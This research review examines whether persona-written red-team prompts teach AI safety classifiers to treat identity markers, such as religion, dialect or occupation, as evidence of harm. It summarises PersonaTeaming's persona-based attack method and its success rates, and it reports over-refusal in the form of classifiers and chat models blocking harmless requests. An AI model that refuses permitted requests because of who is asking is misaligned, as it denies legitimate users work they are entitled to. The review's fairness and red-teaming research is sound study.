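# Whether persona-conditioned red-team data teaches safety classifiers demographic shortcuts

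## What is a demographic shortcut in a safety classifier?

A safety classifier, also called a guardrail or harm detector, is a model that labels messages to or from an AI system as harmful or harmless. It learns from labelled examples, many of them now written by language models. Some developers have a language model write hostile test prompts in the voice of an invented person with a specified age, race, religion or job. If such prompts end up in a classifier's training data, the classifier could learn to treat a mention of being Muslim, nineteen or a nurse from Lagos as a sign of harm in itself. Such a learned rule is a demographic shortcut. It is still an open question whether persona-written training data produces these shortcuts.

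### What the classifier does

*Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (Hao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic arrangement of safety filters for image generators, and chatbots use the same one. An input filter checks the user's request before it reaches the main model and blocks it if it fails. An output filter then checks what the main model produced and withholds anything that fails from the user.

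According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, classifiers check every request to the company's chatbot, together with whatever else the model reads, including stored memory, search results and files. Depending on the topic, a flag either sends the request to a less capable model or blocks it. So if a user's religion is stored in the chatbot's memory, it can reach the classifier even in a conversation where the user never mentions it.

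A classifier usually outputs a number. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, writes it as a score σ(x) between 0 and 1 for a text x, and the system flags the text if the score is above a threshold τ. Lowering τ catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. In practice, Na notes, operators choose the small rate of false alarms they will tolerate, set τ to match, and then check how much harmful text the classifier still catches.

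*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example of how a safety classifier is trained. Researchers at Meta collected prompts and had one of the company's language models write replies. Meta's in-house red team (staff whose job is to attack the company's own systems) then labelled each prompt and each reply as safe or unsafe and named the category of harm. This produced 13,997 labelled prompts with their replies. The researchers used three quarters of them to train a language model of about seven billion parameters to begin its answer with "safe" or "unsafe", matching the red team's labels. The probability of that first word serves as the score.

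Later training sets are much bigger. Na used 127,465 labelled conversations. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes 1.19 million samples used to train Alibaba's guardrail. Some samples came from people and some from language models, and many of the labels came from votes among other models.

Llama Guard gets a written list of harm categories along with each text, but training still determines how it applies the list. A classifier can learn to rely on anything in the text that helps predict the label, whether or not it relates to harm. The proportion of safe examples in the training data also affects the labels. When the Qwen team doubled that proportion, the resulting model labeled some borderline texts safe instead of unsafe.

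### Red-team data and personas

Red-team data consists of prompts that people or programs write to draw harmful behaviour out of an AI system. Developers use these prompts first for testing, then for training classifiers, because clearly harmful requests are hard to find in ordinary traffic and a classifier has to work against people who are trying to evade it. Inan and colleagues took Llama Guard's prompts from the opening messages in a red-teaming collection that Anthropic had published in 2022. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes a newer method, in which language models write both adversarial prompts and harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

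Red-team data includes harmless prompts. In Llama Guard's set, 7,228 prompts, a little over half, were labelled "safe". When someone judges each prompt separately, the harmless ones go into training as harmless examples. But if a developer labels a whole batch harmful because of where it came from, every sign of identity in the batch gets that label too.

A persona is a short description of an invented person that a developer gives to a language model so that it writes as that person. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite test prompts using personas of red-teaming experts and regular AI users, and the rewritten prompts drew out harmful behaviour more often.

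### The shortcut itself

Take two messages to a chatbot:

- "I'm a Methodist. Which cleaning products should I never mix?"
- "I'm a Muslim. Which cleaning products should I never mix?"

A demographic shortcut is a learned rule that raises a text's harm score because of a sign of group membership that does not make the text harmful. Suppose two harmless prompts ask for the same safety advice, but one user mentions being Methodist and the other mentions being Muslim. If a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 scores the first prompt at 0.22 and the second at 0.57 (the numbers are invented), the Methodist gets an answer while the Muslim is blocked.

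The definition concerns the score, so a shortcut can exist without anyone noticing it. If the second message had scored 0.41, both users would have got their answer, and the difference would have shown only with a more borderline question or a lower threshold. A single pair is also weak evidence of a shortcut, because classifiers can react to many small changes in wording. It takes many pairs to distinguish a consistent pattern from a reaction to one particular phrasing.

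*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), a paper from Google's Jigsaw unit, documented the effect in a classifier for toxic comments trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. In the training data, the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. The study shows that a classifier can learn a demographic shortcut, but it used a small neural network trained on comments by real people, so it does not settle what happens when a large language model learns from synthetic prompts.

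Guardrail developers know that classifiers can learn shortcuts. The Qwen team wrote pairs of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording, such as requests about making a cake and making a bomb, so that a classifier would not treat the verb "make" as evidence of harm in itself. But matching the verbs does not prevent a classifier from treating the speaker's demographics as evidence of harm.

### Whose identity?

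A prompt can involve two kinds of identity. Author identity is the group the writer appears to belong to, and target identity is the group the text is about or aimed at.

To apply a hate speech policy, a classifier has to detect attacks on particular groups. Llama Guard's policy, for example, covers hateful sentiments against people based on characteristics such as race, religion or disability. But a group's name alone doesn't determine whether a statement is hateful. Dixon and colleagues built test sentences that put the same identity word into harmless statements ("I am a ___ person, ask me anything") and toxic ones ("I hate all ___").

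The group under attack also shouldn't affect whether a model refuses, but in practice it does. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) inserted 41 groups into 800 templates for requests to write something demeaning about a group. Among religions, the chat models they tested refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Every request was harmful, so the models were wrong to grant any of them.

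The asker's own group, by contrast, almost never affects whether a request is harmful. There are exceptions, such as when a user who asks for sexual content says they are fourteen, or when someone uses a slur for their own group about themselves, which can be harmless. Occupation is a less clear exception, because Anthropic loosens safeguards for biologists by verifying their organisation, and a user who types "I'm a biologist" hasn't been verified.

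Some evidence suggests that author identity has influenced chat models anyway. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, opened conversations with GPT-3.5 with a short user biography and then made a sensitive request. The model refused requests for illegal or censored information more often when the biography described a younger, female or Asian-American user. I would not rely heavily on the size of these gaps, because ChatGPT wrote the biographies and only the female ones mentioned gender explicitly.

 

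Newer models also seem less sensitive. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, told 16 open-weight models to take on personas and then gave them harmless classification tasks. With personas, Llama2-13B refused 87% of the requests to rate how offensive a text was, but it refused about 75% without one. The much later Llama3.2-3B refused 0.1%. Google's Gemma models, however, refused more in the second generation than in the first. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work probably overestimated the effect of personas. They assigned the persona to the model, not the user, and all of these studies measure refusals by chat models, so they are indirect evidence about classifiers.

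In red-team prompts written through personas, the identity information is mostly about the invented speaker. Texts about a group often use the same words, so a classifier that learned to link "Muslim" with harm from first-person prompts might well also flag a news summary about Muslims.

### Explicit and implicit markers

An identity marker is any sign of group membership in a text. Explicit markers are group names and self-descriptions, like the religion in the cleaning question. Implicit markers suggest a group without naming it, through dialect, a first name or a choice of topic. Li and colleagues found that support for an American football team changed how often GPT-3.5 refused, roughly in line with the politics of the team's fans.

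Dialect is the most researched implicit marker. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reviews evidence that harm detectors disproportionately flag text resembling African American English, even when it contains no racial term. It also describes earlier work in which language models expressed fairly positive stereotypes about African Americans when a prompt named their race, but negative judgments when only the dialect implied it. A test that only swaps group names could therefore miss bias triggered by dialect. Deleting group names from the training data would miss implicit markers too, since a model writing as an invented teenager from Atlanta may change its spelling and topics as well as how it describes itself.

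### The two errors, and who bears them

A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier flags. A false negative is a harmful text that it passes. Here is an invented example with 1,000 prompts:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts | 45 (false positives) | 855 | 900 |
| Harmful prompts | 90 | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that it misses, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. If 100 of the harmless texts mention being Muslim and 20 of the 45 false positives are among them, the false positive rate is 20% for those texts and about 3% for the other 800. The overall rate of 5% does not show this difference.

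False positives primarily affect people with legitimate requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. A retrained classifier later cut biology-related interventions by about 85%. Those blocks depended on what people asked, whereas a demographic shortcut would make false positives depend on who the users are.

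A demographic shortcut can also harm the people a text describes. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three guardrails over sentences from the web and found that each flagged mentions of transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people. Their human annotators would have kept 91.3% of the guardrail-flagged sentences they reviewed. That figure can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary traffic, because the study had only two annotators and its sample deliberately favoured sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

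False negatives hurt people such as the targets of a hateful post or the victims of a crime that the model helped to plan. Both kinds of error depend on the classifier's threshold, so an operator who raises it to reduce false positives for one group will also let through more harmful text from everyone.

How much harm an error causes also depends on how the product uses the classifier's scores. Dixon and colleagues separate bias in a model's scores from unfairness in its effects. In their example, a classifier overreacts to the word "gay". If a website deletes comments with high scores, the classifier silences people who use the word. If the site instead holds every comment for review and starts with the highest scores, the same classifier gets their comments published sooner.

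### Why the question is open

Persona-conditioned data is text that a language model generated while following a persona. If the personas appear mainly in the harmful examples of a training set, identity markers will help to predict the harmful label, and the classifier may use them. This concern is an inference from how training works, and most of the relevant research does not go far enough to confirm it.

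Researchers who study persona methods tend to generate prompts without training a classifier on them. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a follow-up to the paper by Deng and colleagues, lists among its contributions a method for generating prompts, an interface for human testers, an evaluation of attack success and a study with 11 practitioners, but not training a classifier on the prompts.

Research on biased classifiers has the opposite problem, because it usually starts from a finished system. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) points out how hard it is to separate a model's sensitivity to demographic groups from the effects of a dataset's composition. The test set can also mislead. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people, against at most 3.6% for any other group. When the sentence stayed the same and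 only the identity changed, the excess fell to 3.6 percentage points (uncertainty range 0.2 to 7.8). Eight of the 13 false positives involved reclaimed slurs, a kind of test item that exists only for some groups. Much of the apparent shortcut, though perhaps not all of it, came from the choice of test sentences.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a guardrail trained partly on synthetic adversarial examples. Where possible, each harmful example in the training data is paired with a harmless one on a related topic. This pairing might weaken a link between identity and harm, especially if both examples kept the same persona, but it would leave the link in place if the harmless example had no persona.

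A direct test would be to train two copies of a classifier on red-team data containing the same requests, with personas for one copy and without them for the other, and then compare their scores on harmless texts that differ only in the identity mentioned. No published study appears to have done this.

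## How do persona methods put identity into red-team data?

A classifier can learn a demographic shortcut from persona-written prompts only if those prompts contain signs of identity. In practice such signs are easy to find, although a model could follow a persona without leaving any, for instance by changing only the scenario. Some result from what developers ask for, and models add others on their own.

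### Why developers use personas

Human red-teaming is expensive and hard to scale, and long sessions of writing abusive or dangerous prompts can distress the people doing it. Many developers therefore have language models write the prompts. A common method starts with a list of harmful requests, called seed prompts, and has a model rewrite each one many times, combining a category of risk with a style of attack.

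That method does not account for who is asking. Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Teaming*, argue that it should, because the identities and backgrounds of human testers shape the strategies they try and therefore the risks they are likely to find. They took this premise from earlier research, including studies in which ordinary users audited algorithms, and did not test it themselves. The extended version of May 2026, *PersonaTeaming*, says only that backgrounds "may influence" what people find.

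Even if the premise is true, a model writing as a nurse from Lagos may not find the risks that a real nurse from Lagos would. The researchers accept this and did not design their method to imitate real testers. A persona does reliably supply variation. The developer writes a short description of a person, and the model turns it into a tone, vocabulary, motive and set of circumstances. So the model, rather than the developer, determines which parts of the description show up in the prompt.

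### How PersonaTeaming writes its prompts

The team, from Apple and Carnegie Mellon University, built on RainbowPlus, a program that rewrites seed prompts by risk category and attack style. They took up to 150 seed prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and added a persona to the rewriting instructions.

They used two kinds of persona. Expert personas, such as a political strategist, have a name, age, job and location, followed by professional skills and usually a motive. Ordinary-user personas focus more on identity: age, sex, race, ethnicity, religion, political views and wealth. The researchers wrote two of these by hand. Sarah is a 34-year-old stay-at-home mother in Austin who is white, Christian and politically moderate, and has $150,000 to $250,000 in wealth. Kimi is a 27-year-old yoga instructor in Pittsburgh who is Japanese, liberal and not religious.

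The program can also invent personas. For a given seed prompt, a model writes a new persona, and a judge model rates how well the new and current personas each suit that prompt, from 0 to 1. The program keeps the persona with the higher score, or the new one if they tie.

This selection step could tie identities to particular harms. The judge rates how effective a persona would be at producing harmful versions of one specific request. If the judge has absorbed stereotypes about who commits which offence, the selected personas will reflect them. This is an inference, because the published results do not break the generated personas down by race or religion. The template for generated users limits the risk for religion, since the only options are "None" and "Religious", but it leaves race and ethnicity open.

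Every rewritten prompt is meant to be harmful, and the method never has the same personas write harmless requests. This isn't a problem in testing, which the researchers built the method for, but it would leave a training set unbalanced, with these personas appearing only in prompts meant to be harmful.

### What the personas changed

The researchers attacked six models: a larger and a smaller version each of GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 and Gemini 2.5. Attack success is the share of prompts that drew an unsafe reply, as judged by GPT-4o. The diversity score is one minus a measure of how many words the prompts share, so a more varied set scores higher. These are the averages over the six models:

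| Persona added to RainbowPlus | Attack success | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.153 | 0.592 |
| Political strategist (expert) | 0.210 | 0.553 |
| Historical revisionist (expert) | 0.257 | 0.580 |
| Stay-at-home mother (user) | 0.143 | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor (user) | 0.133 | 0.633 |
| Generated experts | 0.223 | 0.632 |
| Generated users | 0.160 | 0.670 |

Generated user personas raised diversity on all six models. They had almost no effect on attack success, which rose on three models, stayed level on one and fell on two. Generated expert personas raised average attack success by almost half.

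In their earlier 2025 tests, Deng and colleagues attacked only GPT-4o, and every persona they added to RainbowPlus improved attack success, including two ordinary users, a mother and a yoga instructor. With five more target models, average attack success for those two personas fell below the baseline.

*PersonaTeaming* gives what it calls a preliminary answer to which parts of a persona matter. It suggests that demographic and everyday details, such as age, job and family situation, mainly increase diversity because they give the model a setting and a vocabulary, while stated motives and goals mainly increase attack success.

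The experiment can't establish this, because the two kinds of persona differ in several ways. Expert personas also have an age and a location. Nobody tested the same persona with and without its demographics, or gave the stay-at-home mother a motive. Some of the results also fit it poorly. The mother's persona is full of demographic detail but produced less varied prompts than using no persona, while the generated experts had much less demographic detail and produced clearly more varied prompts than that baseline. Using many different personas may explain much of the gain in variety, whatever those personas contain.

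If the reading is correct, race, religion and age are in the prompts for variety and have little influence on whether an attack works. A developer who cares mainly about attack success could then leave most of them out.

### Signs of identity in the finished prompts

The researchers compared successful prompts with failed ones to find the words most distinctive of success. For the stay-at-home mother, the top ten entries include "homemade" and the word pair "mom discreetly". In one published prompt, the speaker introduces herself as a concerned stay-at-home mom. So the persona's family role remained after the rewriting, in the text that a classifier would see.

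The word list can't show how often this happens, because it covers only words that distinguish successful prompts from failed ones. A marker that appeared equally often in both would be missing. For generated users, the top ten contains no identity words and consists mostly of storytelling terms, such as "narrative" and "compelling". This is expected when the personas keep changing, since no single group's words can accumulate, but individual prompts may still contain markers. A count of prompts that mention the speaker's age, race, religion or job would settle the question, but the published results do not include one.

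The team also watched 11 industry practitioners write their own personas. All but one wrote at least one persona about themselves, and several included where they grew up or their cultural community. People were more reluctant to escalate to harmful content when they wrote as themselves than when they wrote about an invented third person. One said that writing "I" felt too close. If that pattern holds beyond this small group, which the researchers recruited through their own contacts, the most extreme prompts in such a collection will tend to carry invented identities rather than the writers' own.

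One participant thought most of the rewritten prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group rather than a member speaking. The researchers share this concern and warn that a persona specified by race, religion or wealth can become a caricature, and that developers may come to treat marginalised identities as convenient tools for attack. They advise developers to define personas by what they do and their circumstances, such as working nights or caring for a parent, rather than by what a group is supposedly like. They also recommend involving people from the communities depicted when the stakes are high, and auditing the persona pool for who appears, how they appear and who is absent.

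This is sensible advice about depiction, but a pool could represent every group respectfully and in proportion and still supply only harmful prompts.

### How models stereotype the people they impersonate

There is a larger body of research on what language models write when they take on an identity. Most of it covers harmless text such as self-descriptions, forum posts and opinions, so its relevance to red-team prompts is an inference. But it shows how much a model adds to the few words that describe the identity.

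Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 short self-descriptions as people from 15 groups, each combining a gender with a race or ethnicity. They then removed pronouns and explicit references to gender, race or ethnicity, and trained a simple classifier on the frequencies of the remaining words. The classifier identified the group with 0.96 accuracy for GPT-4's texts and 0.92 for GPT-3.5's.

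Those figures may overstate the classifier's accuracy. The method appears to test each group against all the others combined. If so, always guessing "another group" would be right 80% of the time for one of five races and 93% of the time for one of the 15 combined groups. The word lists are more convincing. GPT-4 described Asian women as "petite" and "delicate", mentioned headscarves and religion when describing Middle Eastern people, and used "strength" and "resilience" for Black women. For white people, it used words like "blue", "blonde" and "freckles".

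Nearly all of these words are neutral or flattering. The generated portraits never used terms such as "criminal" and "violent", which appear on a published list of stereotypes about Black people that the researchers used. A developer who screened persona-written text for insults would therefore find little to remove. The pattern also appeared when the researchers asked for stories, which give a model more to write about besides identity than self-portraits do. Martial arts appeared in stories about Asian characters, and hard work and determination appeared in stories about women of colour.

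Newer models still do this. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) compared responses from real people with 1,512 personas generated by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5. They found that the models emphasized racial markers and overused culturally coded language. A smaller comparison, *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025), suggests why developers might not mind. Its participants found ten AI-generated personas clearer, more informative and more consistent than ten written by people with little experience of the task, but also more stereotypical and too positive to be realistic.

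#### When the persona takes over the topic

A red-team prompt has to be about something, such as fraud or weapons, and the persona could fade once the model has a subject to write on. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, measured whether it does. They had GPT-4 write forum posts as 15 personas, 100 posts for each combination of persona and topic. For each combination they built a scale running from words typical of the topic to words typical of the persona, and located three sets of text on it:

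- *a*: posts by the persona on the topic
- *b*: posts on the same topic by an unspecified "person"
- *c*: posts by the persona with no topic given

The exaggeration score is (*a* − *b*) / (*c* − *b*). A score of 0 means the persona discusses the topic as anyone would. A score of 1 means the topic makes no difference, and the persona writes as it does when its only subject is itself. For example, if *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.5 (invented numbers), the score is 0.5.

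The nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas scored highest, and the man and woman personas were among the lowest. Asked to post about computers and electronics, GPT-4 wrote about identity when its persona was a nonbinary person, but about computers when its persona was just a "person". A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes, since the woman persona, given no topic, produced a post praising her new vacuum cleaner.

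Exaggeration was worst on broad topics such as health and fell steadily as topics became more specific. Red-team seeds are usually specific requests, so persona-written attacks are probably less caricatured than these forum posts. Any remaining exaggeration would also vary between groups, so a classifier's training data would contain stronger signs of identity for some groups than for others.

Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) found a similar pattern in opinion statements. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, they gave seven models a demographic and a political or social opinion and had them write statements from that point of view. The models often stated the demographic outright, with openings such as "As a politically conservative individual". After the researchers filtered these out, a classifier could still distinguish the statements from ones written with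 the same opinion and no demographic, but only with scores of about 0.62 to 0.66, where guessing would give about 0.5. So when a text has a definite subject, much of the identity signal is in the open declaration, and the signal in the remaining wording is faint. It can still affect a classifier that trains on many thousands of examples.

The main finding of Liu and colleagues is that models expressed an assigned opinion 9.7 percentage points less often for personas that go against type, such as a liberal who supports higher military spending, than for stereotypical ones. The gap was widest for political personas, at 92.5% for stereotypical personas and 75.9% for those that go against type. In some cases the model argued for the opinion people expect of the group, although the instructions asked for the opposite. A developer who assigns personas evenly across topics to separate identity from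 subject matter may therefore still get texts that drift back towards the stereotype.

#### The wording of the persona

The amount of stereotyping also depends on how the developer describes the person. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested five open-weight models on 15 groups with nine ways of setting up a persona. They varied how they assigned the role (a direct "You are...", a third-person description or a mock interview) and how they indicated the group (a plain phrase such as "a Hispanic woman", labelled fields, or only a title and surname such as "Ms. Garcia"). They counted the words that distinguished each group's self-descriptions from those of white or male personas.

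Surnames and the interview format produced the fewest such words in every model. The two worst performers, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, were among the largest models tested, so greater size did not help. Although all the instructions were in English, the models sometimes switched to another language when they played Hispanic people. This happened in up to 10.5% of texts, compared with at most 0.8% for any other racial or ethnic group.

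PersonaTeaming tells the model directly that it is embodying the persona, and gives it a name and labelled fields for race and sex. Lutz and colleagues did not test that combination, but in their study direct instructions produced more stereotyped wording than interviews did. A surname is also an identity marker, so replacing "Hispanic" with "Garcia" would not make the data neutral. Surnames are also less predictable markers, and the models sometimes took surnames common among Black Americans to belong to people living in France.

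Developers can also start from real people. In *SYNTHIA*, Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues (2025) had a model write life stories from the posts of about 3,000 users of the social network Bluesky, after removing names, links and contact details. About 18% of the resulting personas contained contradictions, compared with 63% in an earlier collection that a model invented from scratch. Such personas should be less caricatured because their details come from real posts. But the researchers judged them by how well they reproduced survey answers, and nobody appears to have tested how they affect adversarial prompts. A life story can also imply religion, politics or class without naming them, which makes these traits harder to count.

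### Three routes into the text

Suppose a developer's persona is Marisol, a 42-year-old Catholic nurse from El Paso, and the seed prompt asks for help getting into someone else's bank account. Her identity can enter the finished prompt in three ways.

The most obvious way is self-description, as when the persona mentions in the prompt that she is a nurse or a Catholic. The stay-at-home mom in PersonaTeaming entered the data this way, as did the identity announcements that Liu and colleagues had to filter out. A developer can search for these phrases, count them, and delete or swap them without changing the request.

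Identity can also enter through style and vocabulary. Marisol might use a Spanish endearment or a turn of phrase that the model associates with nurses or Texans. Changing "Catholic" to "Lutheran" would leave the Spanish in place. The word lists in *Marked Personas* and the switches out of English are evidence that identity enters this way.

The last way identity enters the data is through the choice of topic or target. The bank account might now belong to Marisol's parish, which would make the prompt about Catholics as well as apparently written by one. A model can make this kind of change unasked, as when a question about electronics became one about identity under the nonbinary persona. In the PersonaTeaming user study, a participant wrote a persona of a product designer, and the rewriting model returned a request for a speech against the needs of disabled people, a target the model had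 chosen itself.

The targeted group can change even without a persona. In one of PersonaTeaming's examples, RainbowPlus on its own turned a seed prompt about women into one about race. A developer can't simply delete the group from such prompts, because it is part of what makes the request harmful. The product designer's job has no bearing on the harm, but it appears in the same sentence as the group and gets the same label.

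## Does an imbalance in training data make a classifier treat identity as evidence of harm?

Harmful prompts from Marisol, the invented nurse, do little damage to real nurses if the phrase "I'm a nurse" appears as often in the harmless examples as in the harmful ones. If it appears less often in the harmless examples, a simple classifier will raise the harm score of anyone who claims to be a nurse, by an amount that can be calculated from the counts. An experiment on human-written comments confirmed that imbalance has this effect.

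### A worked example

A hypothetical training set has 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless prompts. "I'm a nurse" appears in 2,000 of the harmful ones and 100 of the harmless ones, so about 95% of the prompts with the phrase are harmful.

The likelihood ratio measures how much more common the phrase is among harmful prompts than among harmless ones:

P(phrase | harmful) / P(phrase | harmless) = 0.20 / 0.01 = 20

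A simple additive classifier, such as naive Bayes, takes the odds that a text is harmful (the probability that it is harmful divided by the probability that it is harmless) and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of each feature it finds. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so the phrase, whose likelihood ratio is 20, adds ln 20, or about 3.0, to the log-odds of every prompt that contains it.

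Now a real nurse asks a harmless question about the maximum dose of a painkiller. From the rest of the prompt, the classifier estimates a 12% chance of harm, or odds of 0.12 / 0.88 = 0.136. Multiplying by 20 gives odds of 2.73, or a probability of 73%. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier blocks the nurse. The same question passes without the phrase, and its score falls from 12% to about 10%, because leaving out the phrase is weak evidence of harmlessness.

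Adding harmless prompts from nurses shrinks the shift (the total number of harmless prompts stays at 10,000):

| Harmful prompts with the phrase | Harmless prompts with the phrase | Likelihood ratio | Added to log-odds | Score of the nurse's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100 | 20 | 3.0 | 73% |
| 2,000 | 500 | 4 | 1.4 | 35% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 0.7 | 21% |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 0 | 12% |

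For the shift to be zero, the phrase must appear in the same proportion of harmful and harmless prompts, not the same number. If the set had 30,000 harmless prompts, 6,000 of them would need the phrase.

The calculation assumes that the phrase occurs independently of the other words, both within harmful prompts and within harmless ones. Persona-written prompts will often break this assumption. If every prompt that says "I'm a nurse" also mentions a hospital ward, naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice, and the score goes from 12% to 98%. Logistic regression fits all its weights together, so it would divide roughly the same 3.0 between the two phrases. A neural network can learn to ignore a phrase or to use it only in certain contexts. The example therefore shows the direction of the effect, but its size only for the simplest kind of classifier.

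### What unbalances the training set

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists three possible sources of identity bias in toxicity models: the mix of people who post, the labelers' biases, and how developers choose which items to label. Persona-conditioned data has a counterpart to each, since personas stand in for the people who post, and developers choose and label what the personas produce. Nobody appears to have measured these effects in persona data, so what follows is inference from how such datasets are made.

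Many red-teaming programs keep only the attacks that succeed. Some attacks fail because the rewriting model made the request harmless, and discarding them removes the examples in which a persona says something innocent. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill et al., 2021) derives the effect of this kind of filtering. It starts with data in which a word is equally common under both labels. Whenever the word appears with one particular label, the collector discards the example with probability *r*. Among the remaining examples with the word, a share of 1 / (2 − *r*) has the other label.

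With no filtering, the share is 50%. It rises to 67% if the collector discards half of the harmless examples, and to the 95% in the worked example if the collector discards 95% of them (*r* = 0.95). The share does not depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more data in the same way makes the bias easier to detect but does not change it.

Keeping only successful prompts also changes the mix of personas in the data. In PersonaTeaming, prompts from the historical revisionist persona succeeded 1.8 times as often as those from the stay-at-home mother persona. A developer who started with equal numbers of each and kept only the successes would therefore have about 1.8 times as many prompts from the revisionist.

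A larger imbalance probably comes from the harmless half of the data. Persona methods supply only attacks, so the convenient source of harmless prompts is an existing collection of ordinary requests, where few users describe themselves. Any trace of a persona then indicates that a prompt came from the attack set and is therefore labeled harmful.

Fomin (2026) found in *When Benchmarks Lie* that detectors of malicious prompts use the source dataset as a cue. The study combined 18 public datasets containing 105,000 prompts. Six datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. Fomin trained simple classifiers on language models' internal activations and measured their AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. A classifier built on Llama 3.1 had an AUC of 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training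 prompts. The AUC fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn for testing.

Between 28% and 44% of the most influential features depended on particular datasets being in the training mix. A separate classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Mixing labels within each source did not solve the problem, since a gap of 12.5 points remained among datasets that contained both malicious and harmless prompts. Fomin did not look for identity markers among the shortcuts, but a persona could distinguish one source from another.

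Labels can unbalance a training set even when the prompts are balanced. A judge model that already flags an identity too often will label some harmless examples as harmful. In the worked example, this does less damage than leaving out harmless personas. If a judge wrongly labelled 10% of the 2,000 harmless nurse prompts in the last row of the table, the score for the nurse's question would rise only from 12% to 14%. Biased labels are harder to notice, though, because if the same judge labelled the test set, the classifier's errors would be scored as correct.

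### Identity words in Wikipedia comments

The best causal evidence is the 2017 study by Dixon and colleagues, whose toxicity classifier overreacted to the word "gay". Among other identity words in its training comments, "queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall, "homosexual" four times and "muslim" twice. "Feminist" was equally common in both, and "heterosexual" was slightly rarer in toxic comments.

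*Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) reports that 57.4% of the 868 comments containing "gay" in a dataset released by Jigsaw were toxic. About 9.6% of the comments in Jigsaw's general test set were toxic. These figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 13, so the invented ratio of 20 is plausible.

To test whether the imbalance caused the classifier's behaviour or was only correlated with it, Dixon and colleagues changed the imbalance and retrained. For the most affected identity words, they added enough harmless text to bring the share of toxic examples down to the average for the whole dataset. They took the 4,620 extra examples from Wikipedia articles, assuming that published articles are rarely toxic. Of the 1,000 they checked, 99.5% were harmless. For a control model, they added 4,620 random article excerpts instead. They trained each version ten times and tested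 every model on 77,000 template sentences, half of which were toxic.

The measure of bias was the sum of the gaps between each identity word's false positive rate and the overall rate. A lower total means the classifier treats the words more alike.

| | Original data | Random text added | Harmless identity text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gap in false positive rates | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
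| Total gap in false negative rates | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |

Adding harmless text that mentions identity cut the gap in false positive rates by 29%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary comments. Adding random encyclopedia text didn't help, so the improvement didn't come simply from having more of it. The imbalance was therefore a cause of the shortcut.

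The imbalance may not have been the only cause, since most of the gap remained. One possible reason is that encyclopedia articles are written differently from arguments between editors, so the classifier could learn that "gay" is harmless in an article and still treat it as a sign of harm in a comment. If so, balancing persona-written attacks with harmless text of another kind would probably only partly fix the problem.

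The researchers also had to balance the data by length, because toxic comments tended to be short and their classifier was sensitive to length. They matched the share of toxic examples separately for short and long comments. Persona-written prompts may have the opposite problem if descriptions of the speaker make them longer than ordinary requests. A developer who matched the identity words but not the length would then leave length as a clue to the label.

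### Dialect in tweets

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern for dialect, an implicit marker of race. The researchers studied two collections of crowdworker-labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. Twitter accounts don't usually state the user's race, so they used a model that estimates from a tweet's words how likely it is to be in African American English. The estimate correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection (*r* = 0.42) and with "abusive" in the larger one (*r* = 0.35).

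They then trained a classifier on each collection and compared false positive rates on tweets it had not seen:

| Training data | Wrong label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Larger collection | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

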